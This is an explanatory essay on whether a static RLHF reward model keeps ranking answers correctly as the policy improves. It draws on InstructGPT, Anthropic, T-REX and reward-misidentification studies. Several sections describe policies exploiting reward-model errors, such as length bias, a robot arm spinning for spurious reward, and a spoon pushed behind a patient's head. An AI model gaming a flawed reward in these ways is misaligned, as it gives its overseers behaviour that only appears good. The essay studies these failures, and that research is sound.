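# Can a reward model still rank answers correctly after the policy has improved?

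## How a reward model is trained, and how the policy moves away from its data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It uses a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the score, which should be higher the more people would like the answer. Developers fit the reward model to comparisons in which people chose between two answers, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The compared answers mostly come from an early version of the language model, but the reward model has to score answers from later, better versions. Researchers disagree about whether it can still tell which of two such answers is better. Some think the ability to judge answers generalises further than the ability to produce them. Others think a reward model is reliable only on answers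 similar to those it was trained on, or that training a language model to raise its score favours answers that the reward model scores too highly.

The *policy* is the language model being trained. For each prompt $x$, it defines a probability distribution over answers $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

### Demonstrations, comparisons, optimisation

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard three-step recipe as applied to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Hired labellers write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers train a pretrained language model to imitate those answers. The result is the initial policy, $\pi_0$.

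Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers, sampled from OpenAI's models, for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The team trained it to predict which answer in each pair the labellers preferred.

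In the last step, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to raise its average score. People don't label any answers at this stage. Developers can later collect comparisons on the new policy's answers and train a new reward model, but Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons came from the supervised policies and some from policies trained with PPO. The reward model's comparisons therefore come from a *starting distribution* close to $\pi_0$. A reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes is called a *static* reward model.

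### What one comparison teaches

To turn choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If two answers to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. The training loss for a comparison in which a labeller preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice:

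$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is 0.82, so the model predicts that 82% of people would choose the first. The loss is $-\log 0.82$, or 0.20, if the labeller chose the first answer, and $-\log 0.18$, or 1.70, if the labeller chose the second. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in scores has magnitude 0.18 for the expected label and 0.82 for the unexpected one, so the unexpected label changes the scores about four and a half times as strongly.

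Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.5, so the prediction, the loss and the slope don't change. The loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would have no effect either. You therefore can't tell from a score of 2.0 alone whether an answer is good. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their account of an early Anthropic assistant, that "only relative scores are meaningful". Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

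Bradley-Terry is an approximation because it scores all answers to a prompt on a single scale. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2 points, then A must beat C by 4, which means A should be preferred to C 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues would expect the real gap between A and C to be smaller, even when both 2-point gaps are correct.

### Accuracy depends on whose answers are in the test

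The usual check on a reward model is its *ranking accuracy*, the share of answer pairs that it orders as the true preference does. Write $r^*$ for the true reward and $D$ for the distribution that supplies the pairs:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_D(r) = \Pr_{(y,y')\sim D}\big[\,r(x,y) > r(x,y') \;\text{ exactly when }\; r^*(x,y) > r^*(x,y')\,\big].$$

Random guessing scores 50%. Nobody can observe $r^*$, so researchers measure agreement with labels instead, and labellers often disagree. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%. This is good evidence that what a reward model learns from one group's preferences carries over to another group. The experiment did not test later policies, because only the labellers changed and the answers still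 came from the same source.

The subscript $D$ matters because accuracy can differ widely between the starting distribution and the current policy's. A conventional test set is a random sample of the comparisons that the developers held back from training, so it measures accuracy on the starting distribution. *On-policy accuracy* is ranking accuracy on pairs sampled from the current policy. Suppose the initial policy writes very long answers 1% of the time, and the reward model ranks pairs of long answers no better than chance but gets every other kind of pair right 75% of the time. Only one test pair in 10,000 consists of two long answers, so the held-out accuracy is 75%. Halfway through training, half the policy's answers are long, a quarter of its pairs consist of two long answers, and on-policy accuracy is 69%. By the end, 90% of answers are long and on-policy accuracy is 55%. The held-out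 accuracy is still 75%, and would be the same if the reward model were excellent at ranking long answers.

The training loss also depends on where the answers came from, because it averages over the comparisons that the developers collected. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adapts this loss to a later policy by weighting each pair of answers by the ratio of its probability under the later policy to its probability under the initial policy.

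Some researchers now report a reward model's accuracy separately for each source of answers. *D2PO* (2024) proposes a training method that regularly updates the reward model, and it also tracks the accuracy of a static one at successive points in policy training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports one accuracy for pairs sampled from the initial policy and another for UltraFeedback, a public collection of comparisons between other models' answers. The paper calls the first on-policy, which is correct when training starts but becomes less so with every update.

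On-policy accuracy can also drop because two good answers tend to differ by less than two random ones, which makes them harder to rank. Bai and colleagues tested one reward model on three sets of comparisons. Its accuracy was 74% on answers from their base model, 70% on answers that an earlier reward model had picked out of several samples, and 67% on answers from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The reward model had been trained on all three sources, so a lack of relevant training data is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the effect of harder pairs from that of *distribution shift*, the difference between the answers a reward model learned from and those it has to judge.

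### How far the policy moves

The standard measure of the policy's movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

To estimate the divergence, one samples an answer from the current policy, divides its probability under the current policy by its probability under the initial one, takes the natural logarithm, and averages over many answers and prompts. The result is in nats, and is zero for two identical policies. In the example above, the move from 1% to 90% long answers gives a divergence of 3.8 nats if nothing else about the policy changes.

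Developers commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, so that the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Ouyang and colleagues apply the penalty at every token (the word fragments in which a language model writes) to mitigate *overoptimisation*, which is training past the point where a rising reward-model score still means a rising true reward. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the objective's exact solution: the best policy multiplies each answer's initial probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Adding the same constant to every answer's score has no effect, because it cancels in the rescaling, so only the differences between scores matter. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer scores 1.5 points above another, the ratio of its probability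 to the other's grows by a factor of $e^{15}$, about 3.3 million.

The penalty can be very weak. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 and typically saw divergences below 100 nats, so the penalty rarely lowered the score by more than 0.1, which is enough to change a 50% preference to 52.5%. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

Dong and colleagues state that the average ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$ exceeds $\exp(25)$, or about 72 billion, during RLHF training. They cite a plot by Bai and colleagues that has the square root of the KL divergence on one axis. A value of 5 on that axis is a divergence of 25 nats, which means that the *logarithm* of the ratio averages 25 over the current policy's answers. The average of the ratio itself is then at least $\exp(25)$, so the claim holds wherever the divergence exceeds 25 nats. At that point, the initial policy would almost never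 have written an answer that is typical of the trained policy, and a set of some tens of thousands of comparisons drawn from the initial policy is very unlikely to contain that answer.

The factor of 72 billion is less damning than it sounds, because small changes of wording, compounded over a paragraph, are enough to produce it. Most of the runs in the Anthropic work capped answers at 128 tokens, and 25 nats spread over 128 tokens is about 0.2 nats each, which makes each token about 22% more probable than before. Whether these changes matter to a reward model depends on what changed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that a policy can move a long way in directions that don't affect reward, and that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially.

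*Best-of-n* optimises against a reward model without training the policy, by sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of the kept answers from the initial policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is about 6 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. By this formula, a divergence of 25 nats would take nearly 200 billion samples, but this comparison overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning, which needs far more divergence for the same gain in score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that human judges rated best-of-n and PPO policies with equal average scores as similar in quality, although the PPO policy had diverged further from the initial policy. KL divergence is therefore a fair measure of progress within one method but should not be relied on to compare methods.

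### Counting errors with a gold reward

To measure how often a reward model errs on a new policy's answers, researchers would need people to judge many of those answers at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores, the *gold reward*, as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The team used these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against them. Because the gold model can score any answer without human judges, the team could track the gold reward throughout training.

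The method is still used, now on a larger scale. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a gold model with 70 billion parameters and train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In some experiments, they draw each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so that the labels for close pairs are inconsistent, roughly as human labels are.

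The weakness is that the gold model, which stands in for human judgement, also learned from a limited set of human comparisons. The policy moves away from those comparisons too, yet the experiment treats the gold model's score as correct on every answer, however strange. If the gold model and the smaller one both overrate long answers, the experiment misses their shared mistake. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so the results may not transfer to real settings. They also note that their set-up leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want, as when a labeller picks an answer that merely looks right. Bai and colleagues tried a simpler check. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised against one and evaluated with the other. They likewise warn that the two models may fail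 together. Both designs are better at detecting a reward model's failure than at ruling it out.

### Ranking is a weaker demand than scoring

A reward model scores two answers correctly if the gap between their scores equals the gap between their true rewards. It ranks them correctly as long as the gap has the right sign. For example, a reward model might give scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0 to three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 3. It ranks every pair correctly but predicts preferences poorly, giving a more than 99.9% chance that people prefer the third answer to the second when the true chance is 73%.

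The error does not affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores; *Learning to summarize from human feedback* notes that the method is "invariant to monotonic transformations". PPO also uses the sizes of the gaps, so the same three scores would push the policy towards the third answer much harder than the true rewards would. A reward model can therefore lose its calibration as the policy improves and still rank answers correctly. The narrower question is how often a static reward model gives the higher score to the answer people would prefer, when both answers come from the current policy and that policy has moved far from $\pi_0$.

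## The case that a reward model's judgement carries over to better answers

Open-source developers can rarely afford human comparisons at every stage of training. Many instead train a reward model on existing public comparisons, then use it to label the answers their policy writes. Dong and colleagues point to several groups who found that such labels improve the policy. This is puzzling, because the labels add no human judgement to the public comparisons. They offer a one-sentence conjecture that "the reward model (discriminator) usually generalizes better than the policy (generator)". On this view, a fixed set of comparisons can teach a network to rank answers that are better than any a policy would learn to write from the same data.

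The main example for this view is Pair-RM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. Hoang Tran used it to label successive rounds of answers from a Mistral language model. The resulting model scored 26.4% on AlpacaEval-2, which measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, corrected for length. Mistral-7B-v0.2-it, which had only supervised fine-tuning, scores 17.1%.

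Dong and colleagues then ran a larger version. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a broad mixture of public datasets and kept it fixed for three rounds of policy training. In each round, the current policy wrote several answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. The team trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more probable relative to the other. The initial policy scored 10.2% on AlpacaEval-2, a policy trained with DPO on a fixed dataset scored 22.5%, and the policy trained over three rounds scored 31.3%. The reward model's labels were therefore still useful in the later rounds, when the answers came from a policy that had already improved.

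This evidence is weaker than it looks for a reward model trained on one early policy's answers. Public comparison datasets contain answers from many models, often including strong ones such as ChatGPT, so the improved policy's answers may have stayed close to the reward model's training data. The best and worst of several answers are also easier to rank than two random answers, because they tend to be further apart in quality. When the team pushed the AlpacaEval-2 score to 44.84%, performance on academic benchmarks dropped significantly, so they presented a less heavily optimised model. They also describe labels from people as the ideal and the reward model as an affordable approximation.

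### Millidge's five arguments

In a May 2024 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge took up this conjecture and defended a much broader claim, that alignment likely generalises further than capabilities. Alignment means how well an AI system's goals match the goals people want it to have. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued the opposite, that a system's abilities would carry over to new situations but its good behaviour would not.

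Millidge observes that reward models work without much effort, even though they are often much smaller than the systems they train, sometimes a single layer on top of a language model. He also thinks language models pick up a good understanding of human values from ordinary text, because people discuss their values all the time. But a small reward head is only the last step of a large computation. In an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model, a linear head has about 4,000 weights and computes the score from features that the rest of the network produces. Its success shows that those features predict preferences on the comparison data, but not whether they will predict preferences on later answers.

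*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* offers some direct evidence on the value of a separate head. It compares reward models that share their data, loss function and language model, and differ only in how they compute the score. Some use a separate head, while others derive the score from the probabilities that the language model gives to an answer, as DPO does. The models without a separate head relied more on superficial cues in the wording and often generalised worse, both when the wording changed and on answers like those in training. This gives Millidge some support, since the simple head did better. It also means that good features in the language model are not enough, because two reward models with nearly everything in common can differ in how well their rankings carry over.

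He next argues that a judge can treat an uncertain outcome as bad, whereas an agent has to explore to get anything done. This requires a reward model that can measure its own uncertainty, but a standard one outputs a single number with no error bar. Caution also does little for ranking accuracy. An improved policy's answers may be unfamiliar because they are better, and a rule that marks down unfamiliar answers will rank some of them below worse ones.

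Millidge also appeals to complexity theory, where checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The analogy is imperfect, because a proof checker applies exact rules and so is equally reliable on brilliant and routine proofs, however they were found. A reward model estimates preferences from examples and has no such guarantee. Steven Byrnes (2025) makes a similar distinction in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a response to Millidge and others. Software such as Lean can confirm a formal proof with certainty, but nothing comparable exists for law, macroeconomics or running a business. Byrnes does think that judgement can achieve a lot without a checker, as it did when mathematicians built their subject on a sense of which ideas are plausible and fit together. But that sense improves as mathematicians work, while a static reward model stays the same.

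The last two arguments are that adults find it much easier to criticise an outcome than to bring it about, and that young children know what they want well before they can get it. Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is certainly against it. People can therefore have preferences about outcomes they are far from able to produce. However, a plague is a very easy case because the alternatives differ so much in value, whereas two competent answers to a medical question are much closer. The comparison with children has the further problem that a child who likes something can hardly be wrong about liking it, but a reward model has to estimate what other people prefer and can get it wrong.

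Millidge grants that a reward model may have adversarial inputs, answers that score highly without being good. A policy might find them if it optimises directly against the reward model without regularisation (a constraint such as the KL penalty), especially if the policy is a much more powerful network, as he says it typically is in current systems. This is in tension with his first argument, because the small size that he takes as a sign that judging is easy also makes the reward model easier to exploit.

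### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of human supervision. Optimists picture people staying involved, so an AI system can ask them whenever it is unsure. Pessimists picture a system that keeps generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them, with nobody checking each step. Such a system changes its own situation by inventing options its designers never considered.

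He quotes Yudkowsky's reason for expecting abilities to survive this better than values. A system with a false belief makes predictions that fail, so it can correct the belief, but no such failure reveals a goal that differs slightly from the intended one. Although the argument is about powerful autonomous systems, it also applies to ordinary training with a static reward model. Training changes a policy that writes worse answers, because those answers get lower scores, but it doesn't correct a reward model that ranks answers wrongly.

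Byrnes illustrates the danger with an imaginary designer who built human beings 100,000 years ago. She wanted them to eat well, so she gave them a liking for sweet food and confirmed that it led to good choices among the foods then available in Africa. People later invented ice cream and Coca-Cola, which satisfy that liking far more strongly than any food she tested. In reward-model terms, the liking had high ranking accuracy on the starting distribution, and the people who inherited it then caused the distribution shift themselves.

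The story shows how a ranking can fail, but not how often. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, but he is concerned with the goals an autonomous system will develop, which is a harder problem than ranking two answers to a prompt. One commenter on his essay also questions the analogy. Evolution had to specify human drives in terms of simple sensations such as sweetness, and the commenter expects judgements based on concepts to generalise further. A reward model built on a language model could in principle use a concept such as "nutritious", whereas the taste detector could respond only to sugar.

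### Which errors change the order

A short calculation, which comes from none of these authors, makes the optimistic position more precise. Write the learned score as the true reward plus two errors:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x) + e(x,y).$$

The prompt-level error $b(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, while the answer-level error $e(x,y)$ varies between answers. Let $y_1$ be the better of two answers and $y_2$ the worse. Subtracting their scores gives

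$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \underbrace{r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)}_{\text{true gap } \Delta} - \underbrace{\big[e(x,y_2) - e(x,y_1)\big]}_{\text{error difference } \varepsilon}.$$

The prompt-level error cancels, so the reward model ranks the two answers correctly whenever $\varepsilon < \Delta$. An error that favours the better answer makes $\varepsilon$ negative, so the ranking stays correct.

Suppose the true rewards are 2.0 and 1.0, the prompt-level error is 3.0, and the answer-level errors are $-0.2$ for the better answer and $+0.4$ for the worse. The scores are 4.8 and 4.4. Both are far too high, but the order is correct because the error difference of 0.6 is smaller than the true gap of 1.0. If the worse answer's true reward rises to 1.7 and the errors stay the same, the scores become 4.8 and 5.1. The order is now wrong because the true gap has shrunk to 0.3, which is smaller than the error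 difference.

Answer-level errors also cancel if they are the same for both answers in a pair. If the reward model overrates every long answer by 0.6 and the policy writes only long answers, the error cancels in every pair. When half of the answers are long, half of all pairs contain one long answer and one short one, and the error doesn't cancel in those pairs. For this kind of error, ranking accuracy can drop in the middle of training and recover later.

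The same approach shows how much accuracy falls when pairs become closer and the errors don't grow. Assume that true gaps and error differences, counted with their signs over randomly ordered pairs, are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations $g$ and $s$. Ranking accuracy is then

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{g}{s}\right).$$

With $s = 0.6$, accuracy is 85% when $g$ is 1.2, 75% when $g$ is 0.6, and 65% when $g$ is 0.3. If the policy's answers become more alike in quality, the reward model's errors must shrink in proportion to keep its accuracy constant. Assuming independence favours the reward model, because a policy trained on its scores tends to produce answers that it scores too high.

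Optimists can reply that mistakes on close pairs do little harm. An error difference of 0.6 reverses the order only if the answers' true rewards differ by less than 0.6, so choosing the wrong answer loses less than 0.6 of true reward. This is a good reply as long as the error differences stay small. Before anyone applied the idea to chatbots, researchers in robotics and computer games tested whether the differences stay small on behaviour unlike the training data.

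### Learning from bad players

The most encouraging of these results comes from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019). Its method, T-REX, trains a reward model on a handful of poor attempts at a task, ranked from worst to best, then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy against that reward model. The hope is that the reward model can learn from the ranking what makes one attempt better than another, so that the new policy can outperform all of them.

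For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues trained an agent with the true score and saved 12 full games from different points in its training. They hid the score and the number of lives, so the reward model had to work from the rest of the screen. In most games, they cut the 12 recordings into about 6,000 pairs of short clips. They counted the clip from the better game as the better one and trained the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, which developers also use for language models. A new policy then played 50 million frames without access to the true score.

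The table gives the true scores of the best recorded game and the new policy. It also shows whether the reward model's predictions tracked the true score on games better than those in its training set. The policy's score is the average from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best recorded game | New policy | Did predictions follow the true score? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | Yes |
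| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | Yes |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | Yes |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | Yes |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | Yes |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | Weakly |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | Weakly |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Weakly |

The new policy beat the best recorded score in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled it in four. But only five games clearly support the idea that the ranking carried over. In Q*bert, the policy reached 40 times the best recorded score although the reward model extrapolated poorly. It had learned to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, a strategy that appeared in none of the recorded games. In Pong, the reward model gave higher scores to long games without a clear winner. A policy can evidently improve while the reward model ranks its behaviour badly, so improvement alone does not prove that the ranking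 was good, either here or in the AlpacaEval-2 results.

Results were also mixed for simulated robots trained to move forward as fast as possible without falling. With the learned reward, HalfCheetah and Hopper moved much better than in the demonstrations. For a third robot, Ant, the learned reward's predictions followed the true reward less closely, and in one of two settings the policy did worse than the best demonstration.

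T-REX tolerated a fair amount of noise in the rankings. In the Hopper task, it still worked well with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues also paid people online to compare the Atari recordings. These labels agreed with the true ranking between 63% and 88% of the time, and the new policy still beat the best recording in five of the eight games. In another test, they ranked the learning agent's attempts by when it produced them, assuming that later ones were better. This usually worked about as well.

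Brown and colleagues credit the ranking itself for this success. Even 12 games give 66 pairs, and a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is less likely to rely on accidents of a single game. But most of these tasks are also unusually favourable. In Breakout or Hopper, a good attempt beats a mediocre one in the same way that a mediocre one beats a bad one, by scoring more points or travelling farther. The training method added to this advantage by never comparing a clip from a worse game with an earlier clip from a better one, which pushed the reward model towards scores that rise as a game goes on. A language model's answers don't always improve so regularly, since more detail may improve a short answer but spoil a long one.

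### High test accuracy and a wrong ranking

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found tasks where the same approach fails badly. Daniel Brown is an author of both papers. The team used three simulated robot tasks, each with a known true reward. In Reacher, the robot has to move the end of its arm to a target; in Feeding, it has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth; and in Itch Scratching, it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. The team added varying amounts of random noise to the actions of an expert policy for each task, then used the true reward to label 52,326 comparisons between the resulting attempts. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and a policy on the reward model, then trained another policy directly on the true reward.

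The first number in each pair in the table is for the policy trained on the learned reward, and the second is for the policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

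All three reward models did very well on held-out comparisons but scored the bad policy higher than the good one, which is an error of ranking and not merely of calibration. The good policy's behaviour should have been familiar, because the training data included successful attempts. The data lacked the particular bad behaviour that the new policy discovered. A reward model can therefore fail even if it recognises good behaviour, because it also has to recognise every kind of bad behaviour that the policy might discover during training.

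In Reacher, the policy folded its arm and spun very fast. The true reward doesn't depend on the arm's speed, but speed and high reward were slightly correlated by chance in the training data, so the learned reward increased a little with speed. This small error became disastrous at high speeds. For example, if a learned reward wrongly added 0.05 points per unit of speed, and speeds in the training data differed by at most 4 units, the error would change the gap between two scores by at most 0.2, which would rarely change their order. With the same weight, a robot that spins at 200 units would get 10 extra points.

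The Feeding robot failed for a different reason. In nearly all the training attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. There, the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's ranks attempts as well as the distance between them does. The reward model learned the signed difference, so its score kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the patient's head. Adding more comparisons would not fix this if none of them showed the spoon behind the head, because both measures would give the same rankings.

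*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this mistake reward confusion, meaning that the reward model has learned to rely on a spurious correlation in its data. Reward confusion differs from a well-known failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training and agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin. The reward in CoinRun was correct but the policy generalised badly, much as Dong and colleagues' conjecture would suggest. In the robot tasks, the reward model generalised badly, while reinforcement learning worked as intended.

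Higher test accuracy did not reliably lead to better policies. Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% that had learned from less data. Noise in the preferences made the policies much worse but left test accuracy high. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean labels on the situations in the comparison data, but further from it on the situations that the policy reached in training. In a preliminary test, the team added a penalty for leaving the training data, but the policy exploited errors in the penalty and did even worse. This counts against relying on regularisation to deal with the adversarial inputs that Millidge concedes, although it was one attempt with one kind of penalty.

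It isn't clear why T-REX succeeded where these reward models failed, but the difference between their tasks may explain it. Extending a trend from the training data works for a running robot, which does better the further it goes, but not for a spoon that has to reach a mouth and stop there. The T-REX robots also had a hand-written penalty on joint effort, which may have discouraged behaviour like the spinning in Reacher. The source of the training attempts probably isn't the reason, because Tien and colleagues also tried saved versions of a learning agent, as in T-REX, and did no better with them than with noisy experts.

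A similar but much milder problem may already have appeared in language models. Dong and colleagues found that their reward model's scores had an average correlation of only 0.06 with the length of the initial policy's answers. Yet the policy's answers were significantly longer after training. They suspected that the reward model's bias was the cause, so they tried a reward that subtracts a penalty for length. As with the robot's speed, a correlation that hardly matters on the starting distribution may matter a great deal once a policy is trained to raise the reward.

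The robot results don't transfer directly to chatbots, because these reward models were small networks that learned everything from the comparisons. In the Itch Scratching experiments, the reward model had all the information it needed, but more data, a larger network and perfect labels did not produce a robot that could scratch. Performance improved dramatically when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether the robot had scratched the itch. A pretrained language model may already have useful concepts of this kind, such as whether an argument is valid or a claim is true. These would help a reward model built on it, but the reward model still has to learn from the comparisons to use them instead of simpler cues such as length or wording.

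## The case that its judgement holds only near the data it learned from

The robots' reward models failed on behaviour that their comparisons didn't contain. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Johannes Ackermann, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama, gives a general reason to expect such failures in language models too, even with unlimited data. A reward model can't match human preferences exactly, so training finds the closest fit for the initial policy's answers. A different fit may be best for later answers.

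### Why more of the same data doesn't help

The design of a reward model determines which scoring functions it can represent, and training picks one of them by setting the weights $\theta$. Write $L_\pi(\theta)$ for the average Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of answers sampled from a policy $\pi$. Developers minimise this loss on comparisons of the initial policy's answers. As they collect more comparisons, the trained weights approach

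$$\theta_0 = \arg\min_\theta L_{\pi_0}(\theta).$$

A later policy $\pi$ needs a reward model that works on its own answers, and the best available one has the weights $\theta_\pi = \arg\min_\theta L_\pi(\theta)$. Because $\theta_\pi$ is the minimiser, no other weights can have a lower loss on these answers:

$$L_\pi(\theta_0) \ge L_\pi(\theta_\pi).$$

This inequality doesn't depend on the number of comparisons. More comparisons from the initial policy bring the trained weights closer to $\theta_0$ but don't narrow the gap between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_\pi$. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent because it doesn't converge to the right value even with unlimited data. The paper draws the same conclusion about the policy, since a policy that is optimal for the scores under $\theta_0$ may not be optimal for those under $\theta_\pi$.

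The two sides of the inequality are equal if the reward model can represent the true reward, because the true reward then minimises the loss on every policy's answers and the same weights are best throughout training. The argument therefore holds only if the reward model is *misspecified*, meaning that no function it can represent equals the true reward. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama assume that this is generally the case.

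Their argument is a case of an older result about *covariate shift*, where the inputs to a model change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Here an input is a prompt with two answers, and the label is the answer that people prefer. People's preference between two given answers doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so only the inputs change. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that ordinary training finds the model closest to the truth on the training distribution, and that this model can be very different from the best one for the test distribution.

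The inequality is about loss, and a reward model with higher loss doesn't necessarily rank answers less accurately. A misspecified reward model may therefore rank later answers wrongly, but this isn't certain.

### An example with errors and length

A made-up example shows how the ranking can fail. Suppose a reward model can score an answer only by adding a term for its number of errors and a term for its length. It trains on answers of 50 to 150 words and learns to subtract 1 point per error and add 0.02 points per word. The true reward follows the same formula for answers of up to 200 words. Beyond that, people find answers too long, and each extra word lowers the true reward by 0.02 points, while the reward model still adds 0.02.

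| Errors | Words | Learned score | True reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 140 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 220 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 300 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

For the two short answers, the learned score and the true reward are both higher for the one with a single error. For the two long answers, the learned score is higher for the one with two errors. It predicts that 35% of people would choose the 220-word answer, when 93% would. The error-cancellation condition fails here because the scores of the long answers are too high by 0.8 and 4.0, and the difference of 3.2 is larger than the true gap of 2.6.

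The learned score is already exactly right for short answers, so another million comparisons of them would not change it, and no held-out test on them could reveal the problem. Yet the same class of scores contains a better one for long answers. If the policy writes only answers of more than 200 words, subtracting 1 point per error and 0.02 points per word ranks every pair correctly. The best weight on length therefore changes from $+0.02$ for the initial policy's answers to $-0.02$ for the later policy's.

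The original score still ranks many long answers correctly. When both answers have more than 200 words, it gets the order wrong only if the difference in their word counts is more than 50 times the difference in their error counts. For example, it would correctly prefer a 220-word answer with one error to a 230-word answer with three. How much ranking accuracy falls therefore depends on how much the later answers vary in length compared with how much they vary in number of errors.

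The failure in this example would occur even if the policy started to write longer answers for a reason unrelated to the reward model's mistakes. Training for a high score adds another danger, because it selects for answers that the reward model overrates.

### When the shift alone does no harm

The converse is also a theorem. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study models that can represent the truth. They prove that ordinary training on the old distribution then works on the new one, given enough data and certain regularity conditions. With high probability, the excess loss on the new distribution is at most

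$$c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_{\pi}\,\mathcal{I}_{0}^{-1}\big)\,\log(d/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of old examples, $d$ is the number of weights, $c$ is a constant, and the bound fails with probability at most $2\delta$. The matrices $\mathcal{I}_0$ and $\mathcal{I}_\pi$ are the Fisher information of the old and new distributions, which measures how precisely examples from each would determine the weights. The trace is large if the new examples depend heavily on weights about which the old ones provide little information. But it doesn't grow with $n$, so the excess loss shrinks to zero as data accumulates.

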